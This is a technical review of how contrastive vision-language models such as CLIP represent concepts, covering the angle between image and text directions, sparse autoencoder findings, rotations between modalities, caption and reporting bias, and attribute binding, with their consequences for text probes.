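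$$\mathbf{x}=\sum_i z_i\,\boldsymbol{\phi}_i \qquad\qquad \mathbf{y}=\sum_i z_i\,\boldsymbol{\psi}_i$$

where $z_i$ is the amount of concept $i$ in the pair, $\boldsymbol{\phi}_i$ is the concept's direction among images and $\boldsymbol{\psi}_i$ is its direction among texts, all of length 1. A text probe that matches the text direction of concept $k$ perfectly then gives the image the score

$$\mathbf{x}\cdot\boldsymbol{\psi}_k = z_k\,(\boldsymbol{\phi}_k\cdot\boldsymbol{\psi}_k)+\sum_{i\neq k} z_i\,(\boldsymbol{\phi}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\psi}_k)$$

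The first term is the signal, and the sum is interference from everything else in the image. If the two directions coincide, $\boldsymbol{\phi}_k\cdot\boldsymbol{\psi}_k$ is 1 and the probe receives the whole signal. People who use text probes usually assume that the directions coincide.

### Measuring the angle

In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption on CLIP and three similar models, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2. For each model they trained two sparse autoencoders, one on embeddings of COCO photographs and the other on embeddings of the captions. Each autoencoder had a dictionary of 8,192 directions, usually called features, and represented every embedding with eight of them. The two autoencoders were trained separately, so training did not push their dictionaries together or apart. Each also learned a fixed bias vector, which can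 absorb the average embedding. The constant offset between image and text embeddings should therefore not produce a difference in direction, although the bias may not absorb all of it.

The features are unlabeled, so the researchers matched image features to text features by running both autoencoders on photographs and their captions and correlating the activity of every image feature with that of every text feature. They measured the cosine distance, one minus the cosine, between the two directions in each pair. More strongly correlated pairs were closer, but even pairs with a correlation of 0.8 or more did not cluster near zero distance in any of the four models. The same was true of larger versions of the models. In one CLIP pair, both features responded to baseball and their activity had a correlation of 0.67, but the distance was 0.42, an angle of about 55 degrees.

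Two features can be active together without representing the same concept. An image feature for crowds in a stadium, for example, would also be active alongside captions about baseball. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with COCO's human annotations, which list the objects in each photograph. They used 65 categories that appeared in at least 50 images and at least 50 captions. For each category, they chose the image feature that best separated photographs with the object from those without it and, independently, the text feature that best separated captions mentioning the object from the rest. The mean cosine distance between the two features was 0.511, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.489, or an angle of about 61 degrees.

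Some of the 64-degree angle between image and text features is measurement error. When Lee and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same modality from different random starts, co-active features had an average cosine distance of 0.17, compared with 0.56 for co-active pairs of an image feature and a text feature. If the errors in each run are independent, we can estimate their effect by dividing the cosine across modalities (0.44) by the cosine within one modality (0.83). This gives a corrected cosine of 0.53, which reduces the angle only to 58 degrees. The correction doesn't account for errors shared by all runs.

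The angle was smaller for the features that the autoencoders found most consistently. In about 4% of the pairs, both features ranked in the top 5% for stability across runs, and the mean distance for these pairs was 0.27, or 43 degrees. This may be because their directions are better estimated. Lee and colleagues suggest another mechanism. Contrastive training rewards similarity between matching images and text, and a concept contributes to that similarity in proportion to how often and how strongly it appears, so training aligns common concepts more closely. This would make the difference real if stable features tend to be the common ones. If Lee and colleagues are right, the angle between a text probe and its target is larger for rare concepts than the average suggests.

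The figure of 61 degrees is rough for other reasons too. The co-activation method paired the two features picked out by the annotations for only 29 of the 65 categories. Many categories evidently have no single obvious feature, and the method may sometimes have compared a text feature for dogs in general with an image feature for dogs indoors. All 65 categories are common objects, so the comparison did not directly test attributes such as stripes. A caption feature also differs from the vector of a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", which may be closer to the image direction or further from it. Images also do not always provide a single direction for comparison, since Sonthalia and colleagues found that the direction from two to three changed greatly between kinds of picture.

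Lee and colleagues also prove that if images and their captions have different embeddings, at least one concept must have different directions in images and text. The proof assumes that an image and its caption contain the same concepts in the same amounts. But captions leave out much of what is in the image, so the embeddings would differ even if every concept had the same direction in both. The evidence for different directions therefore comes from the measurements, not from this proof.

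### What 61 degrees costs a probe

A text probe at this angle to the image direction $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ consists of two perpendicular parts:

$$\mathbf{t}=0.489\,\boldsymbol{\phi}+0.872\,\mathbf{r}$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ has length 1 and contains none of the concept. The score rises by only 0.489 for each unit of the concept, so the probe keeps about half the signal. That would be harmless if everything else in the score shrank too, since a user could double the scores. But a probe of length 1 picks up roughly the same amount of unrelated variation wherever it points, so the ratio of signal to noise also falls by half. Suppose a correctly aimed probe separates pictures with and without the concept by two standard deviations. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, its AUROC is 0.92. For the tilted probe the separation is 0.98 standard deviations and the AUROC is 0.76.

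This calculation treats $\mathbf{r}$ as noise. The probe does worse if $\mathbf{r}$ points towards something that usually accompanies the concept. The table shows this for a stripes probe, with the direction of $\mathbf{r}$ varied relative to grass. It assumes that the image directions for stripes and grass are perpendicular, that embeddings have 512 dimensions, and that the shirt picture contains one unit of stripes and the lion picture one unit of grass.

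| Direction of the remainder | Striped shirt indoors | Lion on grassland |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.49 | about ±0.04 |
| 60 degrees from grass | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Straight towards grass | 0.49 | 0.87 |

In the last row, the lion outscores the shirt even if the lion's picture contains only 0.6 units of grass. A single accompanying concept of equal strength can outweigh the named one only if the angle exceeds 45 degrees, because below that the remainder is smaller than the signal. The angle for the average COCO category is well above 45 degrees, and the angles for the most stable features are just below it.

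The cosine between the text probe and the image direction is 0.489 in all three rows, so an agreement test would give three very different probes the same score. Lee and colleagues' distances do not show which row describes CLIP either, so an association test is needed to find out.

### Comparing neighbours

Text and image embeddings can also be compared by checking whether concepts have the same neighbours in both. Schrodi and colleagues averaged the image embeddings for each class in a set of labelled photographs and did the same for the texts. For each class, they ranked the other classes by distance, once using images and once using texts, and calculated the share of pairs of classes that the two rankings put in opposite orders. This share, a normalised Kendall distance, is 0 for identical rankings, 1 for reversed ones and about 0.5 for unrelated ones.

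Schrodi and colleagues compared CLIP and SigLIP on CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten categories), CIFAR-100 and three 100-category subsets of ImageNet. CLIP scored 0.34 on CIFAR-10. The other nine results were all between 0.50 and 0.51, so by this measure, the similarities between classes in the image encoder are almost no help in predicting which class names are close to one another. They take this as one reason why simple shifts that close the modality gap do not improve performance.

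The scores of 0.50 are surprising, because one would expect both encoders to put a violin nearer to a cello than to a lorry. Agreement among close neighbours would affect the score even though the measure gives the order of the 80th and 81st neighbours as much weight as the order of the first and second. If two lists of 99 classes had the same first ten in the same order and were otherwise unrelated, they would score about 0.40, so scores of 0.50 rule out even that much agreement. If the orders really were unrelated, no rotation could line up the two sets of concepts, because rotating all the text vectors together preserves every angle between them and therefore the order of each one's neighbours.

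### Whether images and texts share features

If a concept had the same direction in text and in images, a sparse autoencoder trained on both images and captions should have a single feature for it, which would respond, for example, to both pictures of dogs and captions about dogs. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, looked for such features in CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2 (which is trained by prediction instead of contrastive learning). They trained sparse autoencoders on 600,000 embeddings from COCO and computed the share of each feature's activity that came from images. Most shares were close to 0 or 1, and features that responded to only one modality accounted for almost all the activity.

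The model must still match dogs with "dog" somehow, and the researchers propose that single-modality features do it in pairs. For an image feature $i$ and a text feature $j$ with directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_j$, their bridge score is

$$B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\left[z_i^{\text{image}}\,z_j^{\text{text}}\right]\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j)$$

The first factor is large when the two features are active on matching images and captions, and the second is large when they point in similar directions. The links were often many-to-many. For example, an image feature for surfboards had strong links to a cluster of caption features.

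A feature that is active only for images or only for text may still point in a direction that both modalities share. When Papadimitriou and colleagues used features as classifiers to tell images from texts, many performed close to chance, which means their directions were nearly perpendicular to the difference between modalities. They attribute the one-sided activation to the autoencoder keeping only the highest-scoring few features for each input, so that a small difference in score can determine whether a feature is active at all. For example, if pictures of dogs score 0.30 on some direction, captions about dogs score 0.25 and the cut-off is 0.27, the feature will be active only for the pictures.

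Lee and colleagues show mathematically that when concepts are sparse and the dictionary has enough features for every direction, the autoencoder reconstructs best by giving a concept's image and text directions separate features, however close the directions are. When the dictionary has too few features, the autoencoder merges nearby directions, whether or not they mean the same thing. Separate features are therefore evidence that the directions differ, but not that they differ by much.

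Dhimoïla and colleagues object to the split dictionaries on similar grounds in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*. Many dictionaries can reconstruct the same embeddings about equally well, and ordinary training doesn't favor the one with shared features. They assume that a concept shared by both modalities should have the same energy (average squared activity) in each. To encourage this, they reward the autoencoder for representing each image and its caption with similar amounts of the same features. This is stricter than requiring equal energy, because a feature could have equal energy in both modalities while activating on unrelated images and captions.

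They trained dictionaries with and without this preference on a million embeddings from each of six models. They counted a feature as shared if between 5% and 95% of its energy came from images, and used a version of the bridge score to measure how much of the alignment involved at least one shared feature. They also deleted all the single-modality features and measured how often the true partner of an image or caption still ranked first among 256 candidates. Each table cell gives the result for the ordinary dictionary first, then for the one with the preference. The percentages are calculated from the ratios they report.

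| Model | Alignment involving shared features | Matching accuracy lost by deleting single-modality features (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small | 25% → 81% | 22.4 → 12.5 |
| CLIP, large | 61% → 80% | 3.9 → 2.1 |
| OpenCLIP, small | 80% → 94% | 3.7 → 1.8 |
| OpenCLIP, large | 90% → 94% | 0.1 → 0.0 |
| SigLIP | 58% → 69% | 2.3 → 0.6 |
| SigLIP2 | 42% → 60% | 0.7 → −0.6 |

The claim that shared features account for most of the matching between text and images is well supported, but Dhimoïla and colleagues' conclusion that they carry the entire alignment signal is too strong for two models. The small CLIP model loses 12.5 points without the other features, and 40% of SigLIP2's measured alignment is between single-modality features. The weaker claim hardly depends on the added preference. Even with the ordinary dictionary, five of the six models lost less than four points. The small CLIP model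 lost only 5 points with an ordinary dictionary of the type that Papadimitriou and colleagues used. All these losses are relative to the autoencoder's reconstructions, which are less accurate than the original embeddings.

### Whether the preference could create shared features

Rewarding the use of the same features for text and images might produce shared features that the model does not have. Dhimoïla and colleagues checked for this on artificial embeddings with known concept directions and similarities that imitated CLIP's. In the first test, each shared concept had clearly different directions in the two modalities, with a cosine only 0.1 above the average similarity of a matching pair. In the second, the directions were nearly identical, with a cosine of 0.999.

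In the first test, where the directions were far apart, the preference made almost no difference. The match between the recovered features' activity and the true features' activity was 0.83 without it and 0.81 with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the preference does not create false shared features in this case. In the second test, where the directions coincided, it raised the match from 0.29 to 0.52. The ordinary autoencoder had split concepts with a single direction into separate features, and the preference partly corrected this.

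The check covers two settings, and the doubtful cases lie between them. Lee and colleagues analysed the same kind of reward for a single concept whose two directions have cosine $\rho$. If the reward's weight exceeds $2(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$, the best dictionary replaces the two directions with one halfway between them. This threshold is 0.69 for a cosine of 0.489 and 0.31 for a cosine of 0.73, the value for the most stable features, so the reward merges directions more easily when they are closer. These weights are not on the same scale as those in Dhimoïla and colleagues' experiments, where weights below 0.0001 had almost no effect and weights above 0.001 produced useless features that were always active. Dhimoïla and colleagues chose the largest weight that reduced the explained variation by less than 0.05, which makes merging more likely than a smaller weight would.

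A merged feature halfway between two directions that are 61 degrees apart is about 30 degrees from each and has a cosine of 0.86 with both. It can respond well to both images and captions, even though a text probe for the concept would still be 61 degrees from the image direction. The two findings are therefore compatible, because shared features can account for most of the matching even if the model doesn't have a single direction for each concept.

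Lee and colleagues also tried the preference on the 65 COCO categories, using a different type of autoencoder. With one dictionary for both modalities, 16 categories had a single feature that best detected both the object in photographs and its mention in captions. Adding the preference raised this to 18, so the best feature still differed between photographs and captions for most categories.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from weighting features by energy. Dhimoïla and colleagues found that the most energetic single-modality features were near-copies of one another. The text-only ones had an average cosine above 0.95 and were never active together, but collectively they were active on nearly half of the inputs, or nearly all the texts. Such a group acts as a constant for its modality, which is the familiar offset divided among several features. Papadimitriou and colleagues report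 that almost all the activity belongs to one modality or the other. That activity is probably largely the offset, with features that describe content making up a small part of the total.

Neither approach provides much evidence about rare concepts. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five dictionaries on the same SigLIP2 embeddings and found an average similarity of 0.16 between matched features. For the 512 most active features, which accounted for about 99% of the activity, it was 0.92. Features for yaks or Valentine's hearts looked coherent, but they might not appear in another training run. Outside contrastive models, *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) describes features in a multimodal language model that respond to both image patches and words.

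### Translating text directions into image directions

If the directions differ in a regular way, a user could translate a text direction before applying it to images. The most detailed translation looks up each text feature's image partner, as in a dictionary. Lee and colleagues kept their separate autoencoders and paired the text and image features one to one to maximize the total correlation of their activity. To search for elephants, one finds the text feature most active on captions about elephants and uses its image partner's direction.

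They tested this by adding the partner's direction to the embeddings of 100 photographs that lacked the object and checking which pictures were then nearest. Across COCO's 80 categories, the lookup retrieved pictures with the right object more reliably than shared dictionaries did. It also improved caption retrieval using feature activity alone. With CLIP, the true caption ranked first for 16.0% of photographs, compared with 6.1% for an ordinary shared dictionary. On ImageNet classification, however, a shared dictionary with another kind of alignment reward scored slightly higher, at 26.6% against 25.1%. The lookup needs no labels, but it does need many matching images and captions, which makes it less convenient than a text probe. Its accuracy also depends on the pairing, which agreed with the human annotations on fewer than half of the categories.

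A rotation is simpler because it turns all text directions together. Let the rows of $T$ be centred caption vectors and the rows of $A$ the centred vectors of the matching images or sounds. The rotation $Q$ that brings the captions closest to their partners, in total squared distance, comes from a standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition:

$$T^{\top}A=U\Sigma V^{\top} \qquad\qquad Q=UV^{\top}$$

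The columns $\mathbf{u}_i$ of $U$ are perpendicular directions among the texts, and the columns $\mathbf{v}_i$ of $V$ are perpendicular directions among their partners. The pairs $(\mathbf{u}_i, \mathbf{v}_i)$ are in order of how strongly the texts and their partners vary together along them. The rotation turns each $\mathbf{u}_i$ into $\mathbf{v}_i$.

Lee and colleagues applied a rotation of this kind to feature activity instead of to the embeddings. They fitted it on captioned web images and tested it on COCO. The rotation ranked the true caption first for 25.5% of photographs, compared with 18.7% for the one-to-one lookup in the same run, and the true photograph first for 17.5% of captions, compared with 11.4%. However, concepts are harder to name after the rotation because each coordinate is a mixture of many features.

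This success is hard to reconcile with the neighbour orderings, because a rotation can carry over to new data only if captions relate to one another somewhat as their images do. Although one experiment compares single items and the other compares class averages, the chance-level scores for nine out of ten comparisons now look too low. Repeating the neighbour comparison with more weight on the nearest neighbours would help settle this.

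*A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) presents GRACE, a method that explains images using a fixed vocabulary of concepts. GRACE scores an image against the text vector of every concept, and a small network reduces the scores of irrelevant concepts. GRACE then rebuilds the image's embedding as a weighted average of the text vectors after a learned rotation. The researchers chose a rotation because it preserves the similarities between concepts, so "cat" stays as close to "dog". GRACE applies the rotation only when rebuilding the embedding, so the initial scores still come from unrotated text vectors. If one of those vectors points in the wrong direction for its concept in images, only the small network can compensate.

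Any rigid rotation can correct an error that all concepts share, but not errors that differ from concept to concept. For example, if the direction for "stripes" is off by 60 degrees towards grass and the direction for "wheels" is off by 40 degrees towards roads, rotating the whole vocabulary will not fix both.

### The same comparison in audio

CLAP models, which are contrastive models that pair recordings with captions, show a similar pattern. *COMET* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) centred the text and audio embeddings, computed the decomposition above, and compared the two directions in each pair. The dot product $\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_i$ measures how far the best rotation has to turn each text direction to reach its audio partner. It would be 1 for every pair if the two modalities used the same directions.

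The agreement rose briefly over the first few pairs and then fell steeply within the first 100, in embeddings that typically have 768 or 1,024 dimensions. The strength of the shared variation also dropped to almost nothing over that range. Zhu and colleagues compare this structure to a comet, in which the compact head is meaning shared by text and audio and the long tail is variation specific to one or the other. They conclude that the modality gap remaining after centring is structured, whereas earlier work modelled it as random noise.

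The head of the decomposition, where text and audio vary together most, supports the view that the most strongly shared content is the best aligned, as Lee and colleagues' stable features suggest for images. The tail is weaker evidence. Text and audio hardly vary together there, so the decomposition has little information for pairing directions, and low agreement may mean that the two share no concept rather than that they represent one concept in different directions. The decomposition also makes its directions perpendicular, but the directions of real concepts need not be, so a single pair may mix several concepts.

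Discarding the tail still works as a repair. Zhu and colleagues keep only the leading pairs, which makes the embeddings much shorter while preserving retrieval performance. They also tested this on a captioning model that was trained only on text embeddings and then given audio embeddings. With the tail removed, its captions came close to those of systems trained on matched recordings and captions. The equivalent for a text probe would be to keep only the part of the phrase's vector that lies along the leading text directions and map it onto the paired audio directions. If a phrase names something captions seldom mention, its vector may lie mostly in the tail, leaving little to map.

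## What captions leave out and text probes miss

CLIP sometimes misses plainly visible features in a picture. In a test from *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025), CLIP classified photographs of pets with 88% accuracy when the text probes used category names, but only 15% when they described visible features. Descriptions are a harder test because one like "pointed ears" fits many breeds, but CLIP's performance also depends on the kind of feature. According to *Grad-ECLIP* (2025), CLIP handles colour best, then shape and material, and is worst at size and location. A likely reason is that training captions often leave out what is easy to see.

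### Why the image encoder favours objects

Since the image encoder cannot know which details a caption will mention, its best embedding is a compromise between the likely captions. A photograph of a zebra might come with "a zebra", "a striped zebra" or "a zebra at the zoo". If caption $k$ has the embedding $\mathbf{t}_k$ and accompanies such a picture with probability $p_k$, the average cosine between the picture's embedding $\mathbf{x}$ and its caption is

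$$\sum_k p_k\,(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{t}_k)=\mathbf{x}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{t}}\qquad\text{where}\qquad \bar{\mathbf{t}}=\sum_k p_k\,\mathbf{t}_k$$

This is largest when $\mathbf{x}$ points in the same direction as the average caption, $\bar{\mathbf{t}}$.

Suppose every caption names the animal and some also mention its stripes, with the vector (1, 0) for "a zebra" and (0.71, 0.71) for "a striped zebra". A perfectly aimed probe for stripes, (0, 1), then gives the best image embedding a score of 0.71 if all captions mention the stripes, 0.38 if half do, and 0.07 if one in ten does, even though the stripes are equally visible in all three cases. Schrodi and colleagues propose that real encoders behave in the same way, using a smaller scale or fewer dimensions for whatever captions are less likely to mention. As a result, attributes are usually represented less well than objects. This is caption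 bias, the tendency of a contrastive model to represent best the things that captions usually mention when they are in the picture. The text encoder is less affected, because whatever a caption mentions is usually in the picture.

The calculation ignores mismatched pairs, which reward the model for keeping rarer details. The ideal score that Gupta and colleagues derived depends on how much more often a text accompanies this picture than pictures in general. Suppose a fraction $q$ of all pictures contain stripes, and captions mention them for one striped picture in ten and never for other pictures. The ratio is then $0.1/(0.1q)=1/q$. The reporting rate cancels, so rare mentions would not harm an ideal model. Real models probably fall short because an embedding has limited room and rare mentions contribute little to the loss. The rate no longer cancels if captions mention stripes more often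 for some striped things than for others.

### Measuring the bias

Low accuracy on attributes does not prove a bias towards objects. CLIP chose the right object for 45% of the pictures in MIT-States, a dataset with 245 objects and 115 adjectives, and the right adjective for 19%. But adjectives may simply be harder, and several can fit the same picture. Schrodi and colleagues therefore measured how much objects and attributes each affect the similarity between images:

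$$\mathrm{MOAD}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\langle s^{+}_{\text{obj}}-s^{-}_{\text{obj}}\big\rangle-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\langle s^{+}_{\text{att}}-s^{-}_{\text{att}}\big\rangle$$

Here $s^{+}_{\text{obj}}$ is the average cosine between two pictures of the same object, $s^{-}_{\text{obj}}$ is the average cosine between a picture of that object and a picture of something else, and the angle brackets average over all objects. The second half of the formula does the same for attributes. A positive value means that sharing an object makes two pictures more similar than sharing an attribute does. Most of the 98 contrastive models tested had positive values, and those trained on larger datasets had smaller values.

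Attribute words are more common than object words in the two billion captions of LAION-2B, a web collection used to train many open CLIP models. Schrodi and colleagues argue that what matters is how often captions mention a thing when it is in the picture. "Red" may appear in many captions because so many things are red, even though most captions of pictures containing something red don't mention the color.

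One experiment tested how the factors named in captions affect a model, using pictures of handwritten digits that varied in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. Each of five models learned from captions that always named one chosen factor, plus another picked at random. Each model became biased towards the factor its captions always named, whether that was colour, thickness or something else, and the bias was stronger in the image encoder than in the text encoder.

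In a second experiment with the digits, all words had the same overall frequency, but every caption still named the digit, while each attribute appeared in only some captions. The bias towards digits was between 0.34 and 0.41, depending on embedding size. When captions named everything, it fell to between 0.14 and 0.22. Incomplete captions therefore account for much of the bias in this setting, but something else contributes too, perhaps that changing the digit alters more of the picture than changing an attribute. In a third experiment, the researchers kept the pictures the same and raised the number of attributes per caption from one to five, and the bias fell and accuracy rose.

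For a more realistic test, they trained three CLIP models on CC12M, a collection of captioned web images. One model saw full captions, another saw a random half of each caption, and the third saw a random quarter. The full-caption model was clearly better at retrieval than the half-caption model, although their losses on held-out data ended up nearly the same. They did not report these models' object bias, so the evidence that information imbalance causes object bias comes mainly from the digits.

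Reducing the bias does not by itself make a model better at attributes. Across the 98 models, MOAD showed no clear relation to accuracy on attributes, while models better at recognising objects also tended to be better at recognising attributes. MOAD is a difference, so a model can lower it by becoming worse at objects. Accuracy on attributes is therefore a better guide than MOAD for choosing a model for text probes of attributes.

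### What people don't bother to write

Reporting bias is the habit of leaving out what seems obvious or unimportant. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reporting Bias in Visual-Language Datasets*, give the example of two pictures of a dog running with a tennis ball in its mouth. The same caption fits both, although one dog is on snow and the other on grass. Training on such captions does little to help a model tell snow from grass.

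In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) used theories of conversation to predict that captions would omit position, number, negation and time. People try to be brief and relevant. "A cat left of a dog" may overemphasize the cat, and it doesn't specify whether "left" means the viewer's left. Counting six cats takes more effort than writing "a group of cats" and rarely tells readers anything they want to know. No one would caption a picture of a cat and a dog by saying that it contains no parrots.

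To check the predictions, they searched LAION-2B for relevant keywords and inspected 100 matches of each type by hand, because a keyword can appear in a phrase like "right of way" that doesn't describe position. They also tested five sizes of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on LAION, by having each model choose among captions that differed only in the relevant word.

| What the caption expresses | Estimated share of LAION-2B captions | Accuracy of the five models | Accuracy from guessing |
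|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.1% | 26.0–30.6% | 25% |
| Number | 1.7% | 43.4–64.1% | 11.1% |
| Negation | 0.1% | 11.5–13.2% | 25% |
| Time (before or after an event) | 0.2% | 52.0–59.0% | 50% |

The word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of the captions. The models did best on number, the most frequently reported of the four, but the images for that test came from LAION, so the models had probably been trained on many of them. In the negation test, each picture came with four captions of the form "a photo of a car that is not red", and three were wrong because the object did have the attribute. The models scored below chance because those three captions match the picture better when "not" has no effect on the score.

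### Missing from the image or out of reach of the text

When a text probe misses a visible concept, either the image embedding lacks the information or the probe fails to detect it there. A better probe can recover information that is already in the embedding, but missing information calls for a different image encoder.

When a text probe fails to find a concept, a probe trained on images can show whether the embedding contains it. If the image-trained probe finds the concept, the information is there. If it also fails, the information is probably missing, although the probe may have had too few examples, or the embedding may hold the concept in a form that a linear classifier can't detect.

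Caption bias can produce either failure. If captions never mention a feature, training does little to preserve it. If they mention it occasionally, the embedding may keep it at a low weight, like the 0.07 for stripes above. Other variation in the pictures can then affect the text probe's score much more than the feature does, while an image-trained probe can still detect the feature by learning a direction along which little else varies.

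The comparison only works if the image-trained probe detects the concept itself rather than something that accompanies it. Scenes with several objects help test this. A picture of a red cube and a blue sphere contains the same colours and shapes as a picture of a blue cube and a red sphere, so a probe can tell them apart only if the embedding records which colour belongs to which shape, which researchers call binding.

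### Which colour belongs to which object

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested CLIP on three sets of computer-generated scenes with two objects each. CLIP did little better than guessing when choosing between a picture's correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. But linear probes trained on the image embeddings alone correctly answered questions such as "What colour is the cube?" at least 95% of the time.

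| Scenes | CLIP choosing between two captions | Image-trained probe | CLIP choosing after a linear correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes (CLEVR) | 58% | 96% | 95% |
| Animals, with attributes tied to their position (PUG:SPAR) | 53% | 99% | 97% |
| Animals, with attributes placed at random (PUG:SPARE) | 50% | 95% | 94% |

The 12% accuracy expected from guessing among CLEVR's eight colours is too lenient a baseline for the probes, because a probe that detected the two colours in a scene but not which one belonged to the cube would be right half the time. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to recognise attributes without connecting them to objects, and probes on those encoders' image embeddings reached 66%. The 96% for CLIP is well above both 50% and 66%.

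The information becomes harder to read in crowded scenes. Accuracy on image embeddings fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many. In another test, the probe had to detect whether a single red sphere was present among green spheres and red cubes. It was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, while CLIP's own matching of images with captions stayed at chance.

In these scenes, the image embedding contains each object's colour, but the text probe misses it. CLIP's text embeddings contain this information too. Probes trained on captions recovered it almost perfectly, but their weights had cosines of only 0.09 to 0.20 with those of probes trained on images, or angles of 78 to 85 degrees. Lee and colleagues measured an angle of 61 degrees for common objects. CLIP's training rarely requires the two encoders to match on which attribute belongs to which object, because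 a picture's true caption is seldom contrasted with a version that has the attributes swapped.

The correction in the table's last column multiplies every text embedding by a matrix $A$, so the score becomes $\mathbf{x}\cdot A\mathbf{t}$. Koishigarina and colleagues learned $A$ from captioned pictures, using captions with swapped words as extra wrong answers, and left both encoders unchanged. The correction raised the cosines between the two sets of probe weights to between 0.65 and 0.78, but slightly lowered accuracy on pictures of single objects, including ImageNet.

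### Why the correction may not generalise

If embeddings were sums of one vector per concept, they could not represent binding, meaning which attribute belongs to which object. A red cube with a blue sphere would have the same embedding as a blue cube with a red sphere. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) extends this, arguing that no space scored by cosine similarity can represent binding along with everything else expected of CLIP. The argument assumes, among other things, that an attribute contributes the same vector to every object.

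CLIP does not quite satisfy that assumption. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) found that the embedding of a scene is close to a sum of one vector per object. These sums accounted for up to 84% of the variation in CLIP's image embeddings for scenes with randomly placed attributes, compared with 71% for sums of separate concept vectors. When they subtracted the concept vectors, probes could no longer identify individual colours and shapes (accuracy fell from 94% to 5%) but could still identify whole objects such as "red cube" 85% of the time. The remainder is evidently specific to each combination.

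These remainders seem to follow no simple rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from a list of its colours and shapes, then tested them on objects that were not in the training set. The predicted image embeddings identified the right objects less than 20% of the time. If CLIP has in effect memorised a separate vector for each combination, its image and text encoders share no rule that would make them produce matching embeddings for a new one. This is compatible with the success of the image-trained probes, because a probe for the colour of cubes can output "red" only if its training set included red cubes.

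CLIP's design allows such a rule. When the same researchers trained pairs of encoders from scratch on artificial scenes, the encoders learned to bind unseen combinations almost perfectly once training covered about half of the possible objects when there were 400, or 30% to 40% when there were thousands. The successful models combined concepts by multiplying their vectors as well as adding them, so an attribute's contribution depended on the object. In similar experiments with synthetic data, *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP* (Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox, 2025) found that binding suffered when captions were incomplete, mentioned few attributes or described only the most conspicuous object. Larger batches and deliberately confusing wrong captions did not make binding reliable, but suitable data made it almost perfect.

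### When the phrase itself loses the concept

A text probe can also fail because its own vector doesn't contain the concept. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, tested this without images. They wrote captions of up to five sentences from annotated photographs and changed one colour or one relation, for example from "on" to "beneath". They then tested whether a linear probe trained only on the original captions' embeddings could identify the new colour or relation. They ran the same test on counts of each word in the captions.

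On colour, the CLIP embedding was correct 40% of the time and the word counts 42%, with chance at 8%. On relations, the embedding was correct 13% of the time and the word counts 43%, with chance at 6%. CLIP's text embedding therefore kept 94% of the word counts' above-chance accuracy for colour but only 19% for relations. Larger text encoders did no better. The relation could be read almost perfectly from the model's internal vectors at the position of the word itself, so the encoder loses it when condensing the caption into one vector.

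Most text probes use a short phrase instead of five sentences, which reduces the loss. With a single sentence, CLIP preserved 98% of the signal for colour and 52% for relations. Word order is preserved less well. Given pairs such as "cat on mat" and "mat on cat", a probe distinguished the original from the swapped version 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A linear correction cannot restore a relation that the text vector has lost.

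Image encoders appear to hold more information about position than text probes reveal. LLaVA-1.5, a multimodal language model that uses a CLIP image encoder, scored up to 61.7% on Kamath and colleagues' position test, compared with about 30% at best for the contrastive models. This evidence is indirect, because LLaVA receives a separate vector for each patch of the picture and was further trained on questions and answers. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) used 10,800 controlled synthetic pictures and found that information about the number of objects appeared early in the vision encoders of multimodal models. Differences in counting ability between models arose mainly later, when they produced language. These results are correlational, but they suggest that an image encoder may represent number even when a text probe for "three" fails.

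### Whether scale or better captions help

Training on more ordinary captions hardly helps models learn the concepts that captions omit. Kamath and colleagues compared 32 OpenCLIP models trained on 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion image-caption pairs. Accuracy on position and time did not improve with more computing power, and the error rate on negation stayed around 87%. Counting improved so slowly that, by their extrapolation, matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. Even a concept mentioned in only 0.1% of LAION-2B's captions would have about two million examples, so the problem is unlikely to be a simple shortage of examples. Schrodi and colleagues' account fits these results better, since a larger collection of ordinary captions mentions position more times in total, but not in a larger share of the images where it is visible. Adding translated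 captions from other languages lowered accuracy on position, number and time, and raised accuracy on negation only from 11.5% to 15.5%.

Kamath and colleagues found that people who had to write longer captions added more of what they already tended to mention, rather than the kinds of information they usually left out. Specific requests worked better. People captioned 100 COCO photographs under the dataset's original instructions and under instructions that asked for position, number, negation and time. With the specific instructions, captions expressing position rose from 8 to 14, number from 23 to 39, negation from 2 to 52 and time from 2 to 44.

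*Long Story Short* (2025) similarly found that DAC and DCI, two models trained on dense captions, were worse than the original CLIP at retrieving long captions. NegCLIP, which was trained on short COCO captions and versions of them with shuffled words, was much better than CLIP.

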